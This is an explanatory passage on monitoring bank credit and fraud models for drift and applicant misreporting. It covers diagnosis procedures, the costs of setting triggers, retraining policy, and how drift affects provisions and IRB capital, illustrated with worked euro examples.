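As p grows, the largest move matters more, and in the limit only the largest move matters. The set then allows every case to move by up to the radius, exactly as in adversarial training with a fixed limit. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, credit this connection to Staib and Jegelka.

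With a smaller p, the attacker has one budget to divide among all applicants. If the radius is 300 euros of monthly income, the limiting version lets no applicant overstate income by more than 300 euros. With p = 2, if only 5% of applicants lie, each can overstate it by 300/√0.05, or about 1,340 euros. This seems closer to organised fraud, where a few applications contain large lies and the rest are honest.

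The formula still doesn't provide one defence against everything. Bai and colleagues treat a change of label as an infinite distance, so an attacker can alter a case's inputs but not its outcome. This keeps the default rate fixed, so no radius is large enough to include the example portfolio's covariate shift, concept drift or label shift, each of which raises that rate from 2% to 3%. Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence can include these shifts, but they can only give more or less weight to cases already in the reference data, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. They therefore exclude a falsified record whose combination of values has never occurred before. A bank that buys a "distributionally robust" model should ask which distributions the developer had in mind.

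DRO has had disappointing results on tabular data so far. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) trained models on data from one American state and tested them on another. XGBoost without DRO had a mean score of 78.2 and a score of 64.3 for the worst-served group. Three standard DRO methods had mean scores of 73.4 to 74.8 and worst-group scores of 60.9 to 61.2. One of them did slightly better than XGBoost for the worst-served group on test data from the training state (66.4 against 66.1), but not in the new state. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* also cites earlier findings that such methods were ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. Gardner and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that better accuracy on the original population was likely to improve accuracy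 on the new one, so a bank may gain more from a better ordinary model than from DRO.

DRO could still be useful when a bank knows roughly how large a shift will be but not what form it will take, since *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that these conditions favour it. Banks often know the form of a shift but not its size. For example, they know that a recession will raise defaults but not by how much. In that case, the paper finds that a related method called robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss and looks for the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as conditions move away from the training data.

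### Applicants who respond to the model

Most applicants who adjust their answers are not hackers. They have heard that a lender prefers certain values and try to supply them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game with two moves:

1. A decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which accepts (1) or rejects (−1) each input.
2. An applicant with true input x, who knows f, reports the input x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change.

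The decision-maker wants to classify applicants correctly according to their original inputs. Acceptance raises the classifier's output, f, from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so an applicant changes the input only if the effort or expense is less than 2 in the model's units. An adversarial test instead assumes a fixed limit on the size of the change, whether or not the change would be worthwhile for the applicant.

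For example, suppose the bank wants to lend to people who earn more than 2,500 euros a month. Getting the loan is worth 200 euros to an applicant, and each 100 euros of overstated income costs 50 euros in effort or forged documents. Applicants will overstate their income by up to almost 400 euros if they need to. The bank can therefore require a reported income of 2,900 euros, which is worth reaching only for people who really earn more than 2,500. But this rule penalises honesty, because someone who earns 2,700 euros and reports it truthfully will be turned down.

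Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn good classifiers when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were inaccurate. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They also argue against relying on secrecy to prevent gaming, as lenders often do, because information can leak.

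Strategic classification is a form of performative prediction because people change their inputs in response to the model. The changed inputs can still be accurate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement, where the applicant's response improves the true outcome, from gaming, where it changes only the prediction. In the earlier credit card example, paying off the balance may be improvement, while reporting a lower balance without paying it off is gaming.

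Whether a model encourages gaming or real improvement depends on how hard each is, as well as on the model's inputs. Missed payments are mainly a symptom of financial trouble, but if the bank gets the payment record from a credit bureau, the easiest way for a borrower to keep it clean is to pay on time. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. Ordinary training data may not be enough to solve it.

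### Misreporting in the example portfolio

Suppose 5,000 borrowers, 5% of the portfolio, belong to group B but report details that place them in group A. Both groups are within the risk threshold for approval, so these borrowers would have got a loan anyway, but group A pays a lower interest rate. The table compares this with a year in which 5,000 group B borrowers really improve their finances and become as safe as group A.

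| | Average year | Misreporting | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded mix of groups A and B | 80/20 | 85/15 | 85/15 |
| PSI | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Predicted default rate | 2% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Actual default rate | 2% | 2% | 1.75% |
| Default rate in recorded group A | 1% | 1.29% | 1% |
| Default rate in recorded group B | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Model's expected loss (euros) | 10 million | 8.75 million | 8.75 million |
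| Actual expected loss (euros) | 10 million | 10 million | 8.75 million |
| AUC | 0.704 | 0.653 | 0.685 |

Until outcomes arrive, the two cases look the same. The PSI is far below the usual limit of 0.10, and the portfolio seems to have become safer, so a monitoring team has little reason to investigate.

Eventually, 1,100 of the 85,000 borrowers recorded in group A default (800 honest borrowers and 300 who misreported), compared with the 850 the model predicted. This looks like mild concept drift. Every figure in the misreporting column would be the same if group B had really shrunk to 15% of the portfolio and the economy had slightly raised group A's risk. No statistical test that uses only the recorded groups and outcomes can distinguish misreporting from such a shift.

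The lower interest rate makes the problem more expensive. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a group B loan earns the bank 76 euros on average. If group A borrowers pay 100 euros less, the bank loses an average of 18 euros on each group B borrower who gets the group A rate. Across 5,000 such loans, the difference is 470,000 euros.

Retraining corrects the average prediction but doesn't solve the problem. The new model predicts 1.29% for group A, which brings its average prediction back to 2%. But the 80,000 honest borrowers in group A now appear riskier than they are, and those who misreported still appear much safer than they are. If another 5,000 group B borrowers misreport their group, the retrained model will predict about 1.76% on average, while 2% still default. If all of group B did so, every borrower would have the same recorded group and the model couldn't rank them. Hardt and colleagues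 connect this kind of decline to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

### Evidence that separates misreporting from drift

**Failed verification** is the most direct evidence. About 5.9% of recorded group A borrowers misreported, so if the bank checks the income and debts of 50 of them at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one who misreported. A test of default rates would need about 7,700 matured loans for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 1.29%, and those loans take a year to mature. The bank would need even fewer checks if it chose files from recorded group A borrowers who have already defaulted, because 27% of them misreported. Some honest applicants also make mistakes, so the bank should compare the failure rate with that of earlier years.

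**Clustering** can show where the false reports come from. Suppose all 5,000 came through a few brokers who supplied 10,000 of the borrowers in recorded group A. Those brokers' borrowers would default at 3.5% and the rest of the group at 1%, whereas a general economic decline would probably raise defaults in both. Defaults may also cluster among applications that share a device, phone number or employer. A cluster isn't proof of fraud, because a broker may serve riskier customers, and people in the same household or office may share a device.

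**An unusual number of cases just past the threshold** is a warning sign because applicants have no reason to change their reported figures more than they need to. Suppose the model places borrowers in group A if they report at least 2,500 euros of monthly income. If 3,000 borrowers used to report between 2,500 and 2,600 euros and now 8,000 do, with fewer than usual just below 2,500, they are probably responding to the bank's rule. A recession is unlikely to cause a jump at exactly that point. However, people who improve their finances may also stop once they qualify, and a forged payslip can state any income. The bank therefore still has to verify some incomes, including a few well above the threshold.

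## From a monitoring signal to a decision

More defaults than predicted in recorded group A could mean that applicants are misreporting their details, that the economy has weakened or that a data feed has broken. Each problem needs a different response. A monitoring programme settles in advance how the bank will tell them apart and who will act:

1. Rank the models by materiality.
2. Choose measures that can detect each kind of shift.
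3. Set a trigger for each measure, meaning the value at which someone has to investigate.
4. When a measure reaches its trigger, diagnose the cause.
5. Choose a response that repairs that cause.
6. Record the signal, the diagnosis and the decision, including any decision to do nothing.

### Materiality and measures

The April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, from the Federal Reserve and other American agencies, bases materiality on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business the output affects, such as the 1 billion euros of loans in the example portfolio. Purpose matters because a score that feeds into the bank's capital calculation is more important than one that only selects people for advertising. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to record it and watch for changes that would make it material. The guidance also recommends assessing models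 together, because if five minor models use the same credit bureau feed, one fault can affect them all.

No measure detects every kind of change, so a material model needs at least one from each row:

| What may have changed | Early measure | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Missing values, age of the data, failed record matches | Supplier or system log |
| Mix of cases | PSI by input and segment | Unchanged default rates within segments |
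| Relationship between inputs and outcomes | Early missed payments | Calibration by segment once loans mature |
| Honesty of the inputs | Failed income checks, bunching just past a threshold | Defaults clustered by broker or device |

### Setting a trigger from costs

A low trigger detects problems sooner but raises more false alarms. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes this trade-off formally. The conventional PSI limits do not account for the consequences of late detection or a false alarm.

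Suppose a bank processes 100 million card payments a year, 0.1% of them are fraudulent, and each fraud costs 100 euros. That makes 100,000 frauds worth 10 million euros. A model with 80% recall misses 2 million euros of fraud. If recall falls to 70%, it misses 3 million, so the fall costs 1 million euros a year, or about 19,000 euros a week.

The bank could catch those 10,000 extra frauds by flagging more payments, but it would also have to check more legitimate ones. If each check costs 4 euros, checking the frauds themselves costs 40,000 euros. The remaining 960,000 euros would pay for 240,000 false alarms, or 24 for each extra fraud caught. If there were more false alarms than that, it would be cheaper to accept the lower recall.

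As with the fire alarm described earlier, the same costs also give a threshold for individual payments. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with cybersecurity alerts, uses the formula

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For the card payments, a false alarm costs 4 euros and a miss costs 96 (the 100 euros lost minus the 4 euros the bank saved by not checking). The bank should therefore check any payment with more than a 4% chance of being fraudulent.

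Alarms about the model itself follow the same logic. Suppose an investigation costs 10,000 euros, and without it the bank would discover a fall in recall at a review three months later. Investigating now saves up to 250,000 euros, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fall is above 10,000/250,000, or 4%. By this calculation, the team should investigate even if 19 out of 20 alarms are false, but people may stop taking such alarms seriously, which is the "cry wolf" effect that Singh warns about.

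To compare two triggers, the bank also needs to know how often each one misses a real problem. *KAISEN* (2026) tested this on clinical risk models in 48 runs with artificial drift. Raising the trigger from four to eight standard deviations lengthened the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring periods to 52. But the monitor detected the drift in 38 runs instead of 41, and when it did detect the drift, its average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 periods. A degraded model would have scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm, up from 1,800.

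Suppose the fraud monitor performs equally well with weekly periods, recall falls by 10 points once a year, and a fall that the monitor misses lasts half a year. The annual costs in euros would be:

| | Low trigger | High trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating false alarms | 52,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraud before the monitor detects a fall | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| Fraud during falls that the monitor misses | 73,000 | 104,000 |
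| Total | 149,000 | 158,000 |

Without the third row, the high trigger would look cheaper. A bank that compares only false alarms and average delays makes this mistake, because the average delay leaves out falls in recall that the monitor never detects. If recall fell only once every two years, however, the high trigger really would be cheaper. The bank can use its record of past alarms and their causes to help estimate how often recall falls.

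The bank also has to be able to measure recall. With about 1,900 frauds a week, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so a 10-point fall is obvious once the outcomes are known. A company with a hundredth of the payments would have about 19 frauds a week and a standard error of 9 points, nearly as large as the fall. Early figures may also be biased because, as Solozobov notes, confirmed fraud is easier to report than undetected fraud.

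### The order of diagnosis

When a measure reaches its trigger, the bank should look for a data fault first, then a change in the mix of cases, then a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and finally deliberate manipulation.

The bank should check the data feed first, because the check is quick and needs no outcomes, and an undetected fault makes every later calculation unreliable. It should also check then whether recent outcomes have had time to mature. Next, it can test for a change in the mix of cases by reweighting past ones. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is harder to establish because the test usually requires matured loans. The check for manipulation comes last because manipulation can produce the same statistics as the other causes. The best evidence of it comes from individual files, and staff can choose those better once they know which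 segment has changed. But if card losses are rising by the hour, or one broker's applications look suspicious, the bank should investigate manipulation immediately.

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, turns part of this order into a procedure for credit models. KS here is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic described earlier, applied to the scores of defaulters and other borrowers, so it measures discrimination. In the example portfolio it is 60% − 19.2% = 40.8%. When KS falls, the validator takes these steps:

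1. Resample the old and new cases many times to get a 95% interval for the percentage change in KS. Continue only if the whole interval is below the bank's limit, such as −20%.
2. Leave out products and channels that exist in only one period, and reweight the old cases to match the current mix of the others. Stop if the remaining fall is within the limit.
3. Reweight the old cases again to match the current inputs within each segment. Stop if this explains the fall.
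4. Treat any remaining breach as deterioration of the model, and consider changing or rebuilding it.

Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data. In one simulation, the mix of two segments shifted from 70/30 to 30/70 and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, but reweighting explained all but a 1.5% fall. In another, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of cases and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old cases gave 20.7%, so the change in inputs explained the fall. When Wang instead made the model worse, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, while the reweighted old cases still gave 75.4%.

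The procedure has no step for data faults, and the example portfolio shows why it needs one. When the credit bureau's feed reports zero missed payments for half of group B, KS falls from 40.8% to 20.4%. Reweighting the old cases to the recorded 90/10 mix gives a KS of 30.5%, and the observed 20.4% is still 33% lower than that. The bank would conclude that the model had deteriorated and might rebuild it, when it only needed to repair the feed.

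The procedure also starts only if KS falls. In the concept drift case KS rises, as the AUC did, so a bank needs a similar procedure for calibration. Breaches are also hard to confirm in small portfolios. In a sample of 1,000 loans with 20 defaults, KS would have to fall by about 70% before the first step confirmed a breach of the −20% limit.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from a data fault before outcomes arrive. The method takes past cases with known outcomes, introduces the fault that now affects the live data, and weights the cases to match the current mix, using only variables that the fault has not altered. It then runs the model on these cases. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would improve performance. For the broken bureau feed, the bank would set missed payments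 to zero for half of last year's group B and immediately find the drop in KS to 20.4%.

The researchers simulated faults in the 12 public TableShift datasets and in data on customer churn, trip durations and LendingClub loans. When values were missing from the LendingClub data, their method's estimate of the AUC was off by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.021 for reweighting alone and 0.028 for assuming no change. For the F1 score on the same loans, however, assuming no change gave a smaller error than their method (0.029 against 0.034).

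In a 12-week churn example, a failed link to customer profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. Correcting wrong monetary units in a later week would have helped far more. A bank should therefore rank repairs by their effect on the model rather than by the number of records affected. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the churn rate almost doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the method a list of the faults present, so the results do not show how well a bank would find them.

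### Choosing a response

| Response | What it can repair | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | A data fault | Decisions already made on faulty data |
| Recalibrate | Label shift, or concept drift that leaves the ranking intact | Poor ranking |
| Retrain | Concept drift, or covariate shift that exposes a misspecified model | Missing variables, and most adversarial weaknesses |
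| Change the threshold | A change in costs, or a known error in the scores near the threshold | Wrong expected loss |
| Apply an overlay | A known error in a total, for a limited time | Wrong decisions on individual cases |
| Fall back to a simpler model | Faults or manipulation in inputs that the simpler model doesn't use | Usually weaker ranking |
| Withdraw the model | Any serious problem with no safe alternative | The cost and errors of manual decisions |

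The responses have different effects in the bad year, when both groups' default rates double. Lowering the threshold from 7.4% to 3.7% stops the bank from making unprofitable loans to group B, but the model's estimate of the expected loss on existing loans stays at 10 million euros when it should be 20 million. An overlay of 10 million euros corrects the estimate, but the bank keeps approving these loans. Recalibration fixes both problems, but it has to wait for evidence of the new default rates. The bank might therefore start by lowering the threshold and applying an overlay with an expiry date.

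Leaving the model alone may be the right response to the covariate shift caused by the new sales channel. A fallback model is useful only if the bank has tested it beforehand. If the bank has to use a replacement before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests controls such as limiting the replacement's use or monitoring it more closely.

### When to update a model

Rahman and Tabassum, whose comparison of yearly recalibration and retraining appeared earlier, also tested a rule that updates a credit model only when necessary. Each year the rule measures how much the inputs have shifted. It leaves the model unchanged if the shift is small, recalibrates it if the shift is moderate and calibration is poor, and retrains it if the shift is large. The researchers assigned a cost of 5 units to retraining and 1 to recalibration. They defined volatility as the sum of the average yearly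 changes in AUC and in the calibration gap.

| Policy, 2010–2018 | AUC | Calibration gap (percentage points) | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 2.5 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updated when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It achieved more than half the gain in AUC for about a quarter of the cost, but its calibration was only slightly better than the frozen model's. A version with one fewer recalibration had a calibration gap of 2.6 points and a volatility of 0.035. The researchers preferred the steadier version, but a bank that calculates provisions from the probabilities would probably want the smaller calibration gap.

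The study also chose its triggers by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years, which a bank cannot do in advance. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap. The frozen model's interval, 0.033 to 0.078, does not contain its measured value of 0.032, probably because the resampling put the years in random order. The study is reasonable evidence that a bank can save money by updating selectively, but not that doing so makes a model steadier.

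*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with two kinds of alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times. When the model stayed fixed between retrains, the schedule was 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the alarms after sudden or gradual drift in artificial data. Alarms based on a fixed error limit used up most of their retrains on noise before the drift began, while the statistical detector ADWIN often missed gradual drift. Alarms did slightly better when the drift recurred, but this may have been chance. Dasari assumed that outcomes arrive immediately and expects delays to make alarms even less effective.

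When training and deployment took slightly longer than the scheduled interval between retrains, every other retrain was skipped. Similarly, a bank that schedules retraining every six months but needs seven months to validate a model will retrain only once a year.

Retraining may not pay at all. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, prove that the best number of retrains over T periods is at most

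T − √(c/L)

Here c is the cost of one retrain and L is the most that training data one period newer can save in any period. Suppose a validated retrain of the fraud model costs 200,000 euros, and data one month newer adds at most half a point of recall, worth about 4,200 euros a month. Over six months the limit is below zero, so the bank should not retrain. Over a year the limit is five, but this is only an upper bound. Even one retrain, halfway through the year, would save at most 175,000 euros, which is less than it costs.

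A drift detector does not account for this trade-off. On the study's electricity price data, one version of ADWIN triggered one retrain on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best schedule, calculated with hindsight, retrained 5.6 times when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. It is therefore sensible for a bank to review retraining on a schedule, and to respond to an alarm with a diagnosis rather than a retrain.

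### Hazards of automatic retraining

**Immature outcomes.** A system that retrains on the latest loans learns from borrowers who have not had time to default. Using only matured loans can be even worse. In the mortgage study by Yin and colleagues, classifiers trained only on matured loans misjudged recent default rates by a median of 78% during the 2006–2012 crisis period and 116% afterwards, compared with 66% and 59% for those trained on incomplete outcomes. The matured loans came from a very different economy. A method that estimates how long outcomes take to arrive reduced the errors to 38% and 23%. On new data, corrections for immature outcomes cut the error by 73% for small-business loans and 91% for federal civil cases.

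The model's decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one of two types, which makes up a tenth of applicants. In this example, raising the model's score for one type lowers its score for the other. Each retraining on the accepted applicants therefore increases the predicted risk of the other 90%, and the error goes uncorrected because rejected applicants produce no repayment data.

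One proposed method assumes the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. In a lending simulation, it performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known, while reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. The method requires assuming how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. Data on accepted applicants can't establish this, but approving a small random sample of applicants can help estimate it.

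*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of feedback in general. It explains why repeated retraining can stabilize a model even when the model strongly influences its data, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. But a stable model is not necessarily a good one, as the earlier interest rate example showed.

**Poisoned data.** A fraud ring can also change the model through automatic retraining if it can get its payments recorded as legitimate.

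A bank can reduce all three risks by running the new model alongside the old one before switching. It should compare them on a fixed set of verified cases. If many decisions would be different, a person should have to approve the switch.

### What to report to the risk committee

A line such as "PSI 0.196, amber" gives a risk committee almost nothing to decide on. Take instead the earlier example in which 22 of 400 new group B loans missed an early payment, where the bank expected 12. The implied default rate is 11%, with a 95% range of about 6.5% to 15.5%. If those loans are typical of group B, the line could contain:

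| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Early missed payments in group B are 5.5%, against an expected 3% |
| Likely cause | Concept drift, possibly from more temporary contracts; staff found no payment-system fault and no change in the group's share |
| Money at stake | About 5 million euros a year of expected loss above the model's 10 million |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 to 9.5 million euros, and more if early missed payments no longer predict defaults as before |
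| Action | Apply a 5 million euro overlay for three months, record new applicants' contract type, and review group B approvals |
| Owner | Head of unsecured lending, reporting back by 30 June |

The owner should be a named person who has the authority to carry out the action.

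## What drift and attacks mean for provisions and capital

A monitoring result affects provisions and capital only if it leads the bank to change a risk estimate, usually a PD. No rule converts a PSI value into an amount of capital.

A direct conversion would also give wrong answers. In the earlier comparison, the PSI was the same for the new sales channel and the supplier's switch to after-tax income, and zero for the concept drift.

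### The IRB formula

Under the IRB approach, unsecured personal loans usually belong to the class of "other retail exposures". The Basel Committee gives this formula for them:

K = LGD × N[G(PD)/√(1 − R) + √(R/(1 − R)) × G(0.999)] − LGD × PD

R = 0.03 × w + 0.16 × (1 − w), with w = (1 − e^(−35 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−35))

K is the capital required per euro lent. N is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and G is its inverse. R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the shared economy. For group B, with a PD of 6% and an LGD of 50%, the calculation works like this:

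1. The correlation formula gives an R of 4.6%.
2. The N term gives the default rate in an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Here it is 18.0%.
3. Subtracting the average default rate of 6%, which provisions should cover, leaves 12.0%.
4. Multiplying by the LGD gives a K of 6.0%, or 12.0 million euros on group B's 200 million of loans.

| | PD | R | Default rate in the extreme year | K |
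|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 4.07% |
| Group B | 6% | 4.6% | 18.0% | 6.02% |
| Group B after concept drift | 11% | 3.3% | 24.9% | 6.94% |

In an average year, the portfolio needs 800 million × 4.07% + 200 million × 6.02% = 44.6 million euros of capital. These values of K agree with the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which gives risk weights of 45.77% at a PD of 1% and 67.73% at a PD of 6%, both for an LGD of 45%. Multiplying these by 8% and scaling them up to an LGD of 50% gives 4.07% and 6.02%.

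The calculation uses the minimum capital ratio of 8% and leaves out the buffers that banks must hold on top. It assumes an LGD of 50% in good and bad years alike, whereas the formula requires an LGD that reflects a downturn. It also excludes loans already in default, which are treated separately.

### Capital under each type of shift

The next table applies the formula to the three shifts, assuming that each group's new default rate is permanent. All amounts are in millions of euros.

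| | Average year | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | 44.6 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 51.0 |
| Capital reported | 44.6 | 48.5 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| Expected loss | 10.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Expected loss reported | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Total shortfall | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 11.3 |

Under covariate shift, the bank reports the correct figures without anyone intervening, because the model places the additional risky borrowers in group B.

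Concept drift leaves a larger gap in provisions than in capital. Group B's PD nearly doubles, but its K rises only from 6.02% to 6.94%, because the formula assumes that riskier borrowers depend less on the economy and subtracts the expected loss, which has also nearly doubled.

Under label shift, the larger gap is in capital. Group A causes 5.4 million of the 6.4 million euro capital gap. Its PD rises only from 1% to 1.5%, but K is very sensitive to small changes at low PDs, and the group accounts for four fifths of the lending. A bank that watches only its riskiest segment could therefore miss the drift that affects capital most.

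The formula can also estimate how often losses would exceed the bank's provisions and capital. If the bank holds exactly the required amounts, this happens one year in a thousand. After the concept drift, the same 54.6 million euros would be too little about once in 460 years, and after the label shift, about once in 300. These frequencies depend on the formula's assumptions, and nobody can check them against experience. They suggest that undetected drift of this size would weaken the bank but probably not cause it to fail.

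A model's discrimination, or ability to rank borrowers by risk, also affects capital. A model that assigned every borrower the correct average PD of 2% would give the right expected loss, but the bank would need 51.5 million euros of capital instead of 44.6 million. A bank whose model loses discrimination but remains calibrated may therefore face a higher capital requirement.

Even when a bank detects drift, its capital requirement may change slowly, because the PDs in the formula should reflect average default rates "under normal business conditions". If group B defaults at 6% for nine years and 11% in the tenth, its ten-year average rises only to 6.5%. The estimate rises further only if the bank judges the older data unrepresentative.

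### Overlays in provisions

Accounting standards require a faster response. Under IFRS 9, provisions must be unbiased and reflect current conditions and reasonable forecasts. If a bank has good evidence that group B now defaults at 11%, it can't keep provisioning for 6% while it rebuilds the model. It can add an overlay of 5 million euros in the meantime.

Because the estimate must be unbiased, the bank needs a reason for the amount of an overlay and should not add one for general caution. It should remove the overlay once the recalibrated model includes the higher default rate, because otherwise it would count the same 5 million twice.

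The bank should also assign the overlay to group B instead of spreading it over the whole portfolio. IFRS 9 requires a provision for lifetime losses once a loan's credit risk has risen significantly. Suppose the loans have three years left, their balances stay constant, and we ignore discounting. If the rise from 6% to 11% counts as significant, the provision for group B becomes 29.5 million euros, and the total rises from 10 million to 33.5 million. If the model still predicts 6%, the bank therefore misses both the higher default rate and the need to provide for a longer period.

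However, the risk on loans made after the change was already 11% at the start. It has not risen since, so a provision for the next twelve months is still enough.

American banks follow a different standard, CECL (current expected credit losses), which requires a provision for lifetime losses from the day a bank makes a loan. Under the same assumptions, the example portfolio needs a provision of 28.8 million euros in an average year and 41.4 million after the concept drift. If the bank doesn't detect the drift, its provision is 12.6 million too low, compared with 5 million for loans that still carry a twelve-month provision under IFRS 9.

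CECL also lets banks adjust past loss rates, and bankers often call these adjustments qualitative factors. The American agencies' policy statement on credit loss allowances lists changes in lending policy and in the nature and volume of lending among the reasons to adjust. A risk officer who finds that the bank dropped its branch interviews therefore has a recognised reason to propose an adjustment, but still has to estimate its size.

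### When provisions fall short of expected loss

An overlay changes the provision but not the PD in the capital formula. It can still affect capital, because the Basel rules compare a bank's provisions with the expected loss calculated from its IRB estimates. If provisions are lower, the bank must deduct the difference from its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. If they are higher, the bank can count the excess as lower-quality Tier 2 capital, up to 0.6% of its IRB risk-weighted assets.

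Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 times the required capital, or 557 million euros for the example portfolio. After the concept drift, the bank could respond in three ways:

| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raise the IRB estimate only | Expected loss exceeds provisions by 5 million, which the bank deducts from CET1. Required capital rises by 1.8 million. |
| Add the overlay only | The 5 million expense reduces profit and therefore CET1. Up to 3.3 million of the excess provision counts as Tier 2. Required capital stays 1.8 million too low. |
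| Do both | The expense reduces CET1 by 5 million, and required capital rises by 1.8 million. There is no deduction. |

Raising the IRB estimate reduces the bank's capital by 6.8 million euros before tax, whether or not the bank also adds the overlay. The bank therefore can't protect its capital by recognising the drift in its IRB estimates but not in its accounts.

### The margin of conservatism

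IRB estimates, unlike provisions, should include some caution. EU law requires banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) explained how in its 2017 guidelines on PD and LGD estimation. A bank first corrects any known bias, which can raise or lower the estimate. It then adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains, and this can only raise the estimate. The total margin is the sum of three categories:

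| Category | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deficiencies in data or methods | Missed payments recorded as zero for part of the history |
| B | Changes in lending standards, risk appetite, collections or the market, and other sources of additional uncertainty | A new sales channel, or the end of branch interviews |
| C | General estimation error | Too few defaults for a precise estimate |

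Category B is the most relevant to drift, because a change in lending standards can make past default rates a poor predictor of defaults on new loans. The bank can add the margin before those defaults occur. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* notes that the European Central Bank (ECB) kept its detailed expectations on these margins when it revised its guide in June 2026.

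None of the categories mentions adversarial vulnerability. If a bank discovers false incomes in its historical data, category A seems to apply. A weakness that nobody has exploited yet is harder to assign to a category, because it has not distorted the data the bank uses to estimate its PDs.

To see what a margin costs, return to the 400 new group B loans, 22 of which missed an early payment. They imply a default rate of 11%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Suppose the bank judges the change permanent, raises its best estimate to 11% and adds one standard error as the margin, which makes the PD 13.3%. (The EBA doesn't prescribe one standard error.)

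The margin raises required capital by 1.1 million euros and IRB expected loss by 2.3 million. The accounting provision should stay at 15 million because it has to be unbiased, so the bank must also deduct 2.3 million from CET1. This deduction makes up two thirds of the margin's cost. More data would narrow the uncertainty and let the bank reduce the margin, so the bank has a financial reason to collect outcomes quickly.

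### Pillar 2 add-ons

The Basel rules have three pillars. Pillar 1 contains the minimum requirements that banks calculate by formula, Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of each bank, and Pillar 3 covers public disclosure. Under Pillar 2, a supervisor can require more capital for a risk that the formulas omit or understate.

The IRB formula needs this supplement because it calculates the capital for each loan without considering the rest of the portfolio. The Basel Committee calibrated the formula for well-diversified banks and expects others to address their concentrations under Pillar 2. A lender whose borrowers mostly work for one employer could apply the formula correctly and still hold too little capital.

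The EBA's guidelines on supervisory review allow supervisors to require extra capital for a faulty model only temporarily, while the bank repairs it, and only when other measures would be less suitable. In the concept drift case, the 1.8 million euros of missing capital equals 0.33% of the portfolio's risk-weighted assets. The supervisor could require that percentage as extra capital until the bank recalibrates the model. The extra capital would not correct the provisions or stop the bank from making unprofitable loans to group B.

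### Banks that don't use internal models

The ECB (2025) reports that in June 2024 internal models determined about 60% (about 3.7 trillion euros) of the credit-risk-weighted assets of the large banks it supervises directly. The other 40% came from the standardised approach, in which the rules set the risk weights.

Under the Basel version of that approach, most retail loans have a risk weight of 75%. The example portfolio would need 1 billion × 75% × 8% = 60 million euros of capital, whatever the classifier predicted. If the classifier drifts, losses and provisions rise and reduce the bank's capital, but the capital requirement doesn't rise to match.

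The capital requirement can fall slightly when borrowers default. A performing loan of 10,000 euros requires 600 euros of capital. Once it defaults and the bank has provisioned half of it, the remaining 5,000 euros carry a risk weight of 100% and require 400 euros of capital.

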